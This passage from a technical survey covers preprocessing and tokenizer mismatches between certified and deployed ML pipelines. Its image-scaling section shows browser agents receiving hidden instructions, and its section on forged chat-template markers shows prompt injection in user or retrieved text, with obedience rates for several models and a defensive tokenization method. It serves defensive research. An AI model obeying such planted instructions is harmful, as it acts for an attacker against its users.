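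Zhao and colleagues also placed the pictures on web pages and let two of the models operate a browser. Gemini-3-Flash reported a hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, up from 37.33% with baseline images, and GPT-4o did so in 30.33%, up from 12.67%. Harmful actions were far rarer, rising from 2.33% to 4.00% for Gemini-3-Flash and from 1.67% to 3.67% for GPT-4o. If each rate covers the 300 fixed cases, those increases are from 7 to 12 cases and from 5 to 11, and either could be due to chance.

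## Preprocessing faults reported from practice, and tests that catch them

An image-scaling attack requires a specially made file, but a model can also receive the wrong tensor by accident, because a developer made a mistake when rewriting the preprocessing for a phone or because a library update changed a default. Nobody has counted how often this happens across deployed systems, so the evidence comes from help requests, interviews and a few experiments. Figures without a named source are calculations.

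### Faults that developers report

In *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2021) collected Stack Overflow questions and GitHub issues about TensorFlow Lite and Core ML, two frameworks for running trained models on phones. They kept posts with a confirmed solution, classified them by hand and found 304 faults in 287 posts. Only seven of the faults (2.3%) appeared while the app was preparing its input data.

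That figure understates preprocessing mistakes because the study sorts faults by the stage where the symptom appears. If an app doesn't normalize an image, the first symptom is a strange answer from the model, so the mistake counts as an inference fault. Developers fixed 26 of the 110 inference faults by correcting code that prepares the model's input or interprets its output, but Chen and colleagues don't separate the two. If all 26 concerned the input, preprocessing would account for 33 of the 304 faults, or 11%.

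The share is higher among faults that raise no error. In 39 cases the app ran but gave unexpected results, and in 19 of them the fix was in the code before or after the model. Chen and colleagues explain that preprocessing often lies outside the trained model, so developers have to rewrite it for the phone.

All these percentages are based on requests for help, not on deployed apps. Converting the model to the phone's format accounts for 48.4% of the faults, probably in part because a failed conversion produces an error message that a developer can paste into a question. An app that misreads slightly more pictures than it should produces no error message, and its developer may not notice the problem. Developers who have trouble getting an app to read camera pictures also tend to ask about it as an ordinary app problem, without a machine-learning tag, so the search missed their questions.

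Interviews with developers reveal faults that are missing from posts. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), 27 of the most specific categories came only from these interviews. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models* (2024) reports, based on an existing fault taxonomy, that developers omit a preprocessing step more often than they get one wrong.

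Studies of silent faults can count only the faults that somebody noticed. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) gathered 1,168 issues about Keras and TensorFlow and found 77 reproducible bugs, all reported by users, that caused wrong behavior without a crash or an error message. *SysNoise* rates decoder and resize mismatches between training and deployment as very frequent but doesn't give a count.

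### What ML-EXray found on phones

For *ML-EXray* (2021), Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues talked to engineers who ship models on phones and other small devices. The common mistakes were wrong channel order or color conversion, mismatched resizing, wrong numerical range and rotated images. Input requirements can differ even between pretrained models in the same library. In Keras, MobileNet expects RGB values from −1 to 1, DenseNet expects values from 0 to 1, and VGG expects BGR. Giving one model the input meant for another raises no error, and engineers can need weeks or months to find the mistake.

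To measure the damage, Qiu and colleagues introduced one mistake at a time into an image-classification app.

| Mistake | Loss of accuracy across the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Different resize, such as bilinear for area averaging | 1–3% |
| Red and blue swapped | 7–19% |
| Values from 0 to 1 where the model expects −1 to 1 | Up to 20% |
| Picture rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

Object detectors were less sensitive. A wrong channel order or range lowered their scores by up to 4%, and a different resize lowered them by only 0.1%.

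The ML-EXray tool records tensors inside the app and runs the same files through a reference pipeline, so a developer can write checks that compare the tensors from each. For example, if two tensors differ but match after red and blue are swapped, the app has the channels in the wrong order. A preprocessing check takes about four lines of code with ML-EXray instead of 25, and recording adds at most 3 milliseconds per frame.

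ML-EXray first compares accuracy and examines individual tensors only if accuracy has dropped. That order works for debugging but not for checking certificates. For example, switching from Pillow's bilinear filter to its bicubic one barely changes accuracy, so ML-EXray would probably never examine the tensors, even though m could exceed the certified radius.

The reference pipeline can also be wrong. Qiu and colleagues point out that app developers often have to write it themselves without knowing what preprocessing the model's creators assumed. If the developer makes the same wrong assumption in both pipelines, the tensors match and the test passes.

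### Library updates that change pixels

Upgrading a library can change a pipeline's preprocessing even if nobody edits the pipeline's code. Before version 0.17, TorchVision's bilinear and bicubic resizes antialiased Pillow images but, by default, not tensors. According to TorchVision's documentation, version 0.17 made antialiasing the default for tensors too so that the two input types would be treated consistently. When a tensor held a row of pixels repeating 0, 255, 255, 0, shrinking it by a factor of 4 with the default bilinear setting produced white before the update and mid-gray after it. Earlier versions had printed a warning, but anyone who didn't read the logs would have missed it.

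TensorFlow 1's default bilinear resize measured sampling positions from the top-left corner, whereas tf.image.resize in TensorFlow 2 uses half-pixel centers, still without antialiasing by default. This change turned the same row from black to white, a difference of 255 levels.

Hugging Face's Transformers library has "slow" image processors, built on Pillow and NumPy, and "fast" ones, built on TorchVision. The library included a warning that the fast version would become the default, even for models saved with a slow one, and that outputs would differ slightly. Most users can ignore these differences, but a team with certificates has to measure m before accepting the new default, because even one-level pixel changes can add up to a full certified L2 radius.

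Setting every option explicitly in the code, including antialiasing and the choice of processor, protects a pipeline from changes to the library's defaults, but not from changes to how the library implements an option.

### Why teams switch to faster loaders

Teams also change preprocessing deliberately, because it can take longer than running the model. Kang, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Jointly Optimizing Preprocessing and Inference for DNN-based Visual Analytics*, timed both on a cloud machine with an Nvidia T4 GPU. ResNet-50 processed images 7.1 times as fast as the machine's CPU cores could prepare them, and the smaller ResNet-18 was 22.9 times as fast. *Accelerating Data Preprocessing for Efficient Vision Model Inference on Jetson Edge Device* (2026) notes the same problem on small devices.

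As one remedy, Kang and colleagues propose reading stored thumbnails instead of full-size pictures, or decoding files only partially. They retrain the networks for the lower resolution because accuracy can otherwise suffer. Any certificate would also have to be recomputed, since both the weights and P have changed.

A more common remedy is a faster library. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (Iglovikov, 2026) timed eight pipelines that turn JPEG files into normalized batches of 256 images on an Nvidia L4. On the 34 processing recipes that all eight supported, Nvidia's DALI delivered a median of 19.7 batches per second and AlbumentationsX 17.1. DALI was also faster on all 51 recipes the two libraries shared, which makes the benchmark somewhat more credible because Iglovikov maintains AlbumentationsX. For a bilinear resize without antialiasing, AlbumentationsX prepared 4,586 images per second and Pillow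 2,708, although the three AlbumentationsX runs ranged from 3,647 to 7,627.

Iglovikov matched the recipes as closely as the libraries allowed and warns that this does not guarantee identical pixels. The pipelines use different JPEG decoders. Most call a resize function with antialiasing off, while the Pillow version resizes with a general geometric transformation. Pillow-AllSIMD, a faster variant of Pillow, ran in a mode that can change arithmetic precision.

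Some steps with the same name perform different operations. In the "brightness" recipe, AlbumentationsX, DALI and Pillow multiply every value by 1.2, so a gray of 100 becomes 120. TorchVision picks a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, which gives anything from 80 to 120, and Kornia adds 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, which gives 151. Brightness adjustment would normally run only in training, but decoding and resizing run in both training and production.

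The final conversion to 16-bit floating point is comparatively harmless, because rounding shifts a normalized value by less than a tenth of a brightness level. The benchmark measures speed and memory but not pixel differences, so a team that switches loaders still has to measure m.

### Comparing stored tensors

A parity test runs P and P' on the same files and compares the results. When the team issues the certificates, it stores each original file with the tensor P made from it. Every later build, on every type of device, runs P' on those files and compares its tensors with the stored ones.

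*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that no universal rule can detect every silent bug in these libraries because the symptoms vary too much. A parity test for a certified model is simpler because the certificate assumes preprocessing P, so the stored tensor is the correct reference even if P's resize is poor.

The test files should make likely mistakes visible. A useful set includes colorful images, images with fine stripes, images with odd sizes, and portrait images. If the system accepts them, it also includes files with transparency, rotation tags, color profiles or 16-bit values.

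The comparison can use a cryptographic digest, a short fingerprint that in practice matches only if the data are identical. A match means m = 0. The digest has to cover the tensor's shape and number type as well as its bytes, because a mistaken reshape leaves the bytes unchanged. A mismatch doesn't show whether one value differs in its last digit or the whole image is upside down. Digests therefore suit 8-bit images. Floating-point tensors can vary slightly between machines, so they need a numerical comparison.

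The table shows what a passing test guarantees for a 224-by-224 color crop with values from 0 to 1. NumPy's allclose function, which Qiu and colleagues use in their example, accepts differences of about one part in 100,000 by default.

| Test passed | Largest possible m in L∞ | Largest possible m in L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical digest | 0 | 0 |
| NumPy's allclose with default settings | 0.003 levels | 0.004 |
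| No value differs by more than one level | 1 level | 1.52 |
| Same accuracy on a test set | No limit | No limit |

Comparing predictions is less sensitive than comparing tensors. *FetaFix* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) compares a model's outputs image by image before and after conversion to another framework, and repaired 462 of the 755 faults it detected. An earlier version, *Fix-Con* (2023), already covered faults that conversion introduces in the model's input. Comparing predictions works well for finding faults that change the answer, but m can exceed the certified radius even when the answer stays the same.

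### Setting the pass threshold

The certified radius determines how much difference a parity test can allow. Suppose a team promises that a file's label will survive every raw change of length up to ρ. By the transfer condition, the promise holds if (r − m)/g is at least ρ, so the test should pass only if

m ≤ r − g·ρ.

Suppose an image has a certified L2 radius of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the pipeline averages 2-by-2 blocks and rounds the result, which gives it a gain of 1 on 8-bit files. To guarantee a raw radius of 0.3, the team can accept an m of at most 0.2. At that limit, 2,601 of the crop's 150,528 values (1.7%) can differ by one level. A test that allows a one-level difference in every value would accept an m of up to 1.52, which exceeds both the 0.2 limit and the certified radius.

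When setting a tolerance, the norm matters as much as the number of levels. For an L∞ certificate of 4 levels and a gain of 1, a one-level tolerance would be reasonable because it leaves a raw radius of 3 levels.

Certified radii differ between images, so the threshold should be set for each image. The team can store each image's radius next to its reference tensor and have the test compute the threshold from it. If an image's radius is smaller than g·ρ, the promise can't hold for that image even with m = 0.

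An accuracy threshold has no such connection to the certificate. A rule that blocks a release when accuracy falls by half a point would have allowed the swap of Pillow's two filters. It could also block a release in which m is small but the model's own rounding has changed.

### Pinning versions and sharing one artifact

Version pinning fixes the exact release of every library, so that P' stays the same between builds. The pin has to cover the JPEG decoder inside the image library too. Pinning does not make P' equal to P. It also can't be permanent, because image decoders process untrusted files and need security updates. The team has to rerun the parity test after each update.

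It may not be possible to pin a single version across devices in the field. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* notes that embedded hardware can stay in service for more than five years and that a fleet usually mixes old and new boards. The parity test then has to run on each combination of hardware and software, because an old board with a different decoder chip may fail even if a new board passes.

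When training and production share one preprocessing artifact, teams don't need to write the code twice. *The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a review of research and practice, describes how Google's TFX platform exports the data transformations used in training so that production can reuse them. It also reports that teams sometimes want preprocessing to differ between training and production, because production data arrive continuously and need fast processing.

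A shared artifact covers only the steps inside it, so one that starts with decoded pixels leaves out the phone's decoder, color conversion and rotation. If the exported steps become layers of the network, a verifier can analyze them along with the model.

### What a passing test leaves open

A parity test checks a sample of files and can't prove that the rest would pass. If 300 randomly chosen files all pass, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of files from the same source would fail. A fault that affects one file in a thousand would go undetected in about 74% of such tests. The 95% confidence bound doesn't apply to files that an attacker chooses.

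For a certificate computed in advance around one file, measuring m on that file gives one term of the transfer condition. The other term, g, describes how P' treats every altered version of the file. No finite set of comparisons can establish g, so it has to come from an analysis of the deployed code. The analysis must cover any branches, such as a faster decoder that runs only for pictures above a certain size, because adding one row of pixels could make an altered file run through a branch that the original did not.

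## How the same text becomes different tokens

A parity test on images can report the mismatch, measured in brightness levels, and compare it with a certified radius. This is rarely possible for text. If P turns a sentence into nine tokens and P' turns it into ten, nobody can subtract one sequence from the other, so m has no obvious value. As before, figures without a named source are calculations.

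### From bytes to tokens

Each stage of the text pipeline can change the tokens, starting with the first, which decodes bytes into characters. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, the é in "café" takes two bytes. Software that decodes the text as Latin-1, an older encoding, turns those bytes into two characters and produces "cafÃ©".

If the pipeline applies Unicode normalization, the form it uses can change the text the model receives. NFC and NFKC both combine a plain e and a separate accent into a single é, but NFKC also replaces characters that Unicode treats as variants of others, such as the full-width letters in some East Asian text. It turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so "10²" becomes "102" and the model receives the same input for both numbers.

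The pre-tokenizer usually splits the text with a regular expression (a pattern that describes which characters belong together). Later steps never join characters from different pieces, so the splitting rule limits which tokens are possible. According to the documentation of pretokie, a library that reimplements several splitting rules, OpenAI's cl100k rule cuts "DON'T count 12345" into "DON", "'T", " count", " ", "123" and "45". The o200k rule instead keeps "don't" and the space before it in one piece.

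Chat models need more special tokens than the usual start and end markers. A *chat template*, a short program that comes with the model, writes the conversation as one string, with markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. The template usually runs before the tokenizer, which turns each marker into a reserved token.

Truncation cuts off any text beyond the model's maximum length. Because that length is measured in tokens, not characters, a fault earlier in the pipeline can change which words the model receives. For example, a review that one tokenizer splits into 500 tokens fits within a limit of 512. If another tokenizer splits the same review into 540, the last 28 tokens are lost, and they may include the reviewer's verdict.

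### Byte-pair encoding with four merges

*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted byte-pair encoding from data compression. Training starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new symbol. This produces an ordered list of merges. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters (or bytes, in many current models) and applies the merges in the same order.

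Suppose a toy vocabulary has single characters and four merges: l + o, lo + w, e + r, and low + er. The table shows how it encodes "lower", first as normally typed and then with an invisible character (shown as a dot) between the o and the w.

| After merge | "lower" | "lower" with an invisible character |
|---|---|---|
| None | l, o, w, e, r | l, o, ·, w, e, r |
| l + o | lo, w, e, r | lo, ·, w, e, r |
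| lo + w | low, e, r | lo, ·, w, e, r |
| e + r | low, er | lo, ·, w, er |
| low + er | lower | lo, ·, w, er |

The first string becomes one token and the second becomes four, although they look the same on a screen. The invisible character separates "lo" from "w", so "low" never forms, and the last merge, which needs "low", can't apply either. In a byte-level vocabulary, the second string could take six tokens because a zero-width space is three bytes in UTF-8.

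### Different readings of the merge list

Two programs with the same vocabulary and merge list can still split the same text into different tokens. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) describes two ways to apply a merge list. Standard byte-pair encoding goes through the list once from top to bottom. SentencePiece, a tokenizer library from Google, always applies the highest-ranked merge available, even if that means going back up the list.

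The difference changes the output if low + er is moved to the top of the toy list. The standard method tries that merge first, finds neither "low" nor "er", and never returns to it, so "lower" ends up as two tokens. SentencePiece builds "low" and "er", then applies the top merge and produces one token. Training on pair counts can't produce this order, because both parts must exist before training can join them, but a converted or edited list might have it. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund, 2023) likewise treats the relation between SentencePiece and Hugging Face's tokenizers as dependent on how the merge rules were constructed. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* proposes reordering the list so that the standard method gives the same result as SentencePiece.

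### Splitting rules in llama.cpp and Mistral's tokenizer

llama.cpp is an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers. It has its own tokenizer code, so its developers have to reproduce each model's splitting rule. In late April 2024 they worked on *llama : improve BPE pre-processing + LLaMA 3 and Deepseek support* (2024), which added the rules for both model families, a field in the model file that names the right rule, and tokenizer tests.

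The new code could not repair files that people had already made. As smcleod noted in a Hugging Face discussion, many compressed versions of Llama 3 lacked the new field. For these, llama.cpp used a default rule, but it now printed a warning that output quality would suffer and advised regenerating the model. A public conversion service also needed a rebuild to support the change.

Llama 3's splitting rule cuts long numbers into groups of at most three digits, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. A rule without this limit would keep all five digits together, and the merges might then divide the number elsewhere. llama.cpp's *tokenizer : BPE fixes* keeps Llama 3's original pattern as a comment above the adapted one. The original ignores case in contractions such as "'t", while the adaptation lists both cases of each letter. Because the patterns are written differently, only testing or careful reading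 can show whether they split text the same way.

In *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch*, Mistral AI reported a similar problem with its own model, Mistral Small 3.1, whose Hugging Face version had the wrong splitting pattern. When "The" appears in single quotation marks, the official tokenizer encodes the word and each quotation mark separately, while the faulty version splits the word into "T" and "he". This happens because the faulty pattern includes the contraction "'t" in upper or lower case, so it matches the opening quotation mark and the T as if they were the end of a word like "DON'T".

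The fix is an option called fix_mistral_regex, which the user has to turn on when loading the tokenizer. Mistral AI found a discrepancy in less than 1% of tokens, but at a rate of 1%, 63% of 100-token texts would contain at least one if the errors were independent. In practice the errors probably cluster in texts with many quotations, which would lower that share.

Turning on the option is wrong for some models. Mistral AI says that anyone who fine-tuned the model with the Hugging Face tokenizer before the fix used a "broken" one. A model fine-tuned that way was trained on the faulty splits, so correcting the tokenizer only in production would introduce a new mismatch. The warning about the fault has also appeared for unrelated models. One user complained of seeing it a few thousand times while loading a Llama 3 tokenizer, and people soon ignore warnings like that.

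### Spaces, start tokens and faster tokenizers

Hugging Face has two versions of many tokenizers, a "slow" one in Python and a "fast" one in Rust. For Google's Gemma models, the slow version uses SentencePiece. llama.cpp's developers noticed that SentencePiece and Hugging Face's tokenizer handle long runs of spaces differently. Hugging Face's uses the token for 16 spaces even when the vocabulary has a longer one, so a 20-space indent in code could become one token in SentencePiece and two in Hugging Face's tokenizer. If that Hugging Face tokenizer was the fast version, as seems likely, the slow and fast versions tokenize the same text differently.

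Teams may replace a tokenizer to gain speed, just as they may replace an image loader. In *Peek2*, Zai and Klampanos (2026) replaced the regular expression in cl100k-like rules with a hand-written algorithm. They report that the whole encoding process became up to 1.14 times as fast, with identical results in their tests. Such tests are more convincing if they include unusual spacing, mixed case and several scripts, since tests on ordinary English would miss many of the faults described here.

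Start tokens can appear twice. In Mistral AI's example, the tokenizer automatically adds a start token, number 1, to the text. If a chat template has already written the start marker into the string, the sequence begins with 1, 1. The words are unchanged, but every later token shifts by one position, and position affects a model's calculations.

Templates can also add or remove spaces and line breaks. One Llama model may have several templates in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and another in Hugging Face, according to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), Qwen3 stops after its end-of-message token, but the template adds a line break after that token whenever it reformats the conversation. The stored output and the reformatted conversation therefore differ by one token per reply.

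### Strings that look identical

Two different strings can also look identical to a reader. In *Bad Characters* (2022), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues showed that such strings could make language-processing systems fail. They reported that three hidden changes were enough to break most of the models they tested, and that commercial systems from Microsoft and Google were among those affected. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) attributes the effect mainly to tokenization. Characters missing from a model's vocabulary become an "unknown" token, or the word around them breaks into the wrong pieces, as "lower" did above.

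These results predate most current chat models, so the failure rates are weak evidence about systems in use today. However, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) sent messages with altered characters over SMS and RCS, the newer phone-messaging standard, and found that they arrived intact and looked identical on Android and iOS, so a service can't rely on the messaging network to clean its input.

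Boucher and colleagues recommend sanitizing text before the model receives it. But deleting every invisible character would go too far, because Persian spelling and many combined emoji depend on some of them. P also has to include the filter, as with the median repair against image-scaling attacks. Otherwise, the verified and deployed pipelines produce different tokens for the strings that the filter was meant to handle.

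### When decoded text is encoded again

Tokens can also change when a program decodes a model's own output and encodes it again. With the toy vocabulary, a model might generate "lower" as two tokens, "low" and "er", while the tokenizer encodes it as one. A string generally has many valid token sequences, and Zheng, Liu and colleagues found in *Broken Tokens?* (2025) that models can behave differently on the nonstandard ones.

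This matters in reinforcement learning, where a model writes an answer, a program scores it, and a training step makes the tokens of good answers more likely. The training step should use the tokens the model chose, but many agent programs, which let a model call tools over several turns, pass along only text. Encoding that text again can produce different tokens, so the trainer may adjust the probability of a token the model never produced.

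In October 2025, vLLM and the team behind Microsoft's training framework Agent Lightning called this problem "retokenization drift". In their example, a model generates "HAVING" as the tokens "H" and "AVING", and the tokenizer later encodes it as "HAV" and "ING". They list two other causes that can change the text itself, which are different chat templates and software that converts tool calls into a data structure and back. In an example from LMSYS, the model wrote a tool call without spaces after its colons and commas, and the conversion added them.

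Hugging Face's library can also rewrite earlier messages when a new one arrives. *Agentic RL* (Hugging Face, 2026) checked whether adding a tool's answer to a conversation changed the earlier tokens, using the templates of 19 model families. It did only for Qwen3, whose template writes an empty reasoning block in the latest reply and removes it once another message follows. Changing one line of the template fixes this.

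Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return token IDs along with the text, so a trainer no longer has to re-encode the text. *ProRL Agent* (2026) and *Polar* (2026), two systems for training agents, also keep the tokens the model generated.

Keeping the original tokens is not always enough. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Lightning v1.0* that the agent program may re-encode a reply before sending the next request, so that the model bases its next answer on the new tokens. Some frameworks restore the original tokens when they assemble the training data, which gives the trainer a context the model never received. Recording the exact token sequence that went into each call, along with the tokens that came out, avoids this mismatch.

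### How often re-encoding changes tokens

vLLM says drift leads to unstable training, and Hugging Face warns that the training signal becomes "completely unreliable", but neither gives a measurement to support its claim.

In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) generated 2,048 answers in each of 12 combinations of model and task, decoded them, and encoded them again. The tokens changed in up to 5.2% of the answers, but the highest rates came from one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on school mathematics problems. In the other ten combinations, at most 0.39% of the answers changed. The changed tokens never made up more than 0.08% of all tokens generated. As in the toy example, most changes occurred because the tokenizer joined tokens that the model had produced separately.

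To test how much such changes could matter, Dong and Qin split about one token in 25 and measured how much the training step changed. It changed 0.556 times as much as when they replaced the whole batch of answers. That is a large effect, but they altered at least 50 times as many tokens as they had found altered in the audit.

They also trained 18 pairs of models, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model trained on the original tokens finished with higher accuracy in 14 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the size of the effect remains unclear even at this exaggerated rate.

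Re-encoding unchanged text therefore seems an unlikely cause of serious training failures. Templates and tool calls are more plausible causes. In cases that Dong and Qin constructed, reapplying a template changed the text in four of six conversations, and rebuilding a tool call changed it in all nine. They didn't measure how those changes affect training.

For a verified agent, even a rare change in tokens matters if it occurs in the conversation the certificate covers. A team that stores conversations only as text and encodes them for verification may certify a token sequence that the deployed model never received. Storing the token IDs as well prevents this.

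### Control tokens forged from plain text

A chat template's markers are ordinary strings until the tokenizer turns them into reserved tokens. By default, it does this wherever the strings occur, including in a user's message or a retrieved document. Someone who controls that text can therefore insert a message boundary with the same tokens as one written by the template.

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, tested 256 chat tokenizers from among the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. All 256 accepted forged markers. Turning on split_special_tokens, the usual recommendation, left 56.6% of them vulnerable, because the setting covers only tokens that a model's publisher has labeled as special, and many publishers don't label the markers for tool calls and reasoning. With the setting on, 84.7% of Qwen's tokenizers were still vulnerable, compared with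 none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

Yang and colleagues propose to encode the template and the messages separately. The template layer inserts reserved token numbers directly. Everything else goes through an encoder from which they have removed the table that links marker strings to reserved tokens. If C is the set of reserved tokens and E(t) the set of tokens that this encoder produces from a text t, then

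E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every t.

This holds by construction as long as users can supply only text and not token IDs, so nobody has to search for strings that might break it.

Nameless tokenization passes every character of a message to the model, whereas a filter that deletes markers damages legitimate text about them, such as a software log. In a test that asked models to copy, count or edit markers in a text, average accuracy was 8.5% with standard tokenization, 2.2% with a deleting filter and 59.9% with nameless tokenization. On all the ordinary prompts in the experiments, nameless tokenization produced the same tokens as standard tokenization, so a parity test on those prompts would pass.

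The guarantee concerns tokens, and its effect on behavior is less consistent. Yang and colleagues gave five models data containing a planted instruction to output a test string. The table shows the percentage of the time the models obeyed when the system message described only the task.

| How the instruction appeared | Standard | Nameless |
|---|---|---|
| Without a forged marker | 62.5 | 62.4 |
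| After a forged user message boundary | 99.9 | 92.8 |
| In a forged system message | 46.9 | 68.0 |
| In a forged tool result (two models) | 33.1 | 7.4 |

Text that only resembles a boundary misled the models most of the time. With a differently worded instruction, the forged user boundary worked slightly more often under nameless tokenization, at 92.0% against 90.8%. The forged system message also became more effective, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the method comes "at no cost". The drop for tool results came almost entirely from Qwen3.8-27B, since the other model hardly ever obeyed them.

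The method helped more when the system message also told the models to treat the user's text as data and ignore instructions in it.

| Model | No forged marker, standard | Forged user boundary, standard | Forged user boundary, nameless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 98.3 | 50.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0 | 99.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
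| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |

Llama and Ministral account for nearly all of the average improvement. Both usually did not follow the planted instruction unless a forged boundary made it look like a new message, so removing the reserved tokens made the attack much less effective. GPT-OSS followed the instruction with or without a boundary, so no change to the tokenizer could have fixed that.

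## Robustness certificates for text: words, tokens and characters

A certified radius for an image is a distance between arrays of numbers, while for text it is usually a number of edits. What counts as one edit varies between certificates. *Edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. The sequences can consist of characters, words or tokens, and a change that is small in one unit can be large in another.

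The table gives measurements of five changes to "lower", which is a single token in the last section's toy vocabulary. As before, figures without a named source are calculations.

| "lower" becomes | Character edits | Word edits | Token edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "slower" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "lover" | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "lower" with an invisible character after the o | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| "lo wer" | 1 | 2 | 4 |
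| "cut" | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The invisible character turns one token into four, which takes four token edits (one substitution and three insertions). A certificate for three token edits therefore does not cover this invisible change, although it covers the visible replacement of "lower" with "cut".

### Balls and boxes around word vectors

Certification methods for images can also be applied to a ball around a language model's token embeddings. The radius is then a distance between embeddings, and the guarantee doesn't cover the tokenizer. It also doesn't cover inserting or deleting a token, because that changes the number of embeddings. It covers replacing one token with another only if their embeddings are within that radius of each other.

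A ball around a text's embedding may contain no other text. Suppose a model represents "good" by the vector (1.0, 0.0), "great" by (0.8, 0.4) and "bad" by (0.8, −0.2). The nearest neighbor of "good" is "bad", at a distance of 0.28, so a ball of radius 0.2 around "good" contains no other word. A verifier could prove that the label is constant on this ball, but the proof would cover only the original sentence. Pixel bounds below one brightness level have the same defect, since they contain no other 8-bit image. Enlarging the ball doesn't help here, because "great" is 0.45 away and any ball that reaches it also contains "bad", which ought to change the label of a film review.

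*NLP Verification* (2024) proposes building the region from sentences instead, by enclosing the vectors of many rewordings, as the safeNLP benchmark does. In the example, the smallest box containing "good" and "great" runs from 0.8 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 0.4 in the second, so it excludes "bad".

Because such a box can miss other rewordings, *NLP Verification* recommends measuring how well a verified region generalizes by automatically generating more rewordings and calculating the share that fall inside it. This share is far more informative than the radius because it refers to texts that somebody could send. A larger box would contain more of them, but it is harder to verify and more likely to include a sentence with a different meaning.

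### Lists of allowed substitutions

In 2019, two teams listed the changes an attacker may make instead of using distances between vectors, and computed their certificates with interval bounds. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) describes both methods.

Jia and colleagues gave each word a list of permitted synonyms and drew a box around the vectors for the words on each list. A ten-word sentence with five choices for each word has 9,765,625 variants, but ten boxes cover them all. The theorem guarantees the label for every combination of listed words. It doesn't cover sentences with an unlisted synonym or an inserted word.

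Po-Sen Huang and colleagues certified replacements of characters by their neighbors on an English keyboard. They ran the early layers, up to the layer that pools all positions into one vector, on each text that differs from the original by one replacement, and drew a box around the results. A text had at most 206 of these variants in SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and 722 in AG-News, a collection of short news items. Boxes at the input would not work if any character could replace any other, because each position's box would contain every character's vector, and the region would contain every text of the same length.

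Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that allowing every insertion, deletion and substitution raises those numbers to 33,742 and 85,686. They also found that this interval method took slightly longer than running the whole model on every variant, which gives the exact answer.

Both certificates assume that a substitution leaves the rest of the sequence in place, which holds if each word or character has one vector. A subword tokenizer breaks this assumption. In the toy vocabulary, replacing "lower" with "cut" turns one token into three and shifts every later token by two positions. The proof for the word-level model therefore doesn't apply to the deployed model, even if "cut" was on the list.

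### Deleting words at random

Randomized smoothing can count insertions and deletions too. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, make many copies of a text, delete each word from each copy with probability p, and return the label that a classifier gives most often. The argument is easiest to follow for substitutions. If an attacker replaces r words, a copy loses all of them with probability pʳ, and what remains is the same as it would have been without the attack. The attack can therefore change the share of votes for any label by at most 1 − pʳ. If the top label leads the runner-up by a margin Δ, it stays ahead as long as Δ is at least 2(1 − pʳ), or

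r ≤ log(1 − Δ/2) / log p.

The theorem in *CERT-ED* gives this radius for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions. The method estimates the shares from 4,000 copies, and each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

Δ is at most 1, its value when the vote is unanimous, so the deletion rate determines the largest possible radius. The table shows this maximum next to the results, with accuracy in percent. The last two collections consist of reliable and unreliable news.

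| Texts | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Words deleted | Median radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, news topics | 38 | 94.84 | 93.33 | 80% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 231 | 93.47 | 88.26 | 90% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin, email | 228 | 98.02 | 97.81 | 90% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN, news | 270 | 99.16 | 98.28 | 90% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews, news | 385 | 94.22 | 92.07 | 95% | 8 | 13 |

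An average email keeps only about 23 of its 228 words, and the classifier still detects spam almost as well as before. Accuracy falls more on film reviews, probably because a review's sentiment can depend on a few words. For the same reason, a certified radius of two words isn't always desirable for reviews. Even a radius of one around "The film was not good" guarantees the same label for "The film was good", which means the opposite.

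The guarantee also covers only changes within the certified radius. DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells important words, lowered CERT-ED's accuracy on AG-News from 92.0% to 56.9%, because it can alter more words than the certificate covers. The unprotected classifier's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 43.5%.

The classifier in these experiments is RoBERTa, a language model with its own subword tokenizer. Huang and colleagues delete words before that tokenizer runs, so the tokenizer is part of the certified classifier, just as normalization is when smoothing adds noise to the original pixels. An invisible character inside a word may produce any number of new tokens and still counts as one word edit. If the team replaces the tokenizer in production, the votes may change, and the team has to certify again.

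The guarantee still does not cover the rule that splits text at spaces. If verification treats a non-breaking space as a space but the rule for counting the attacker's edits does not, the two will produce different counts of changed words.

### Counting characters without a tokenizer

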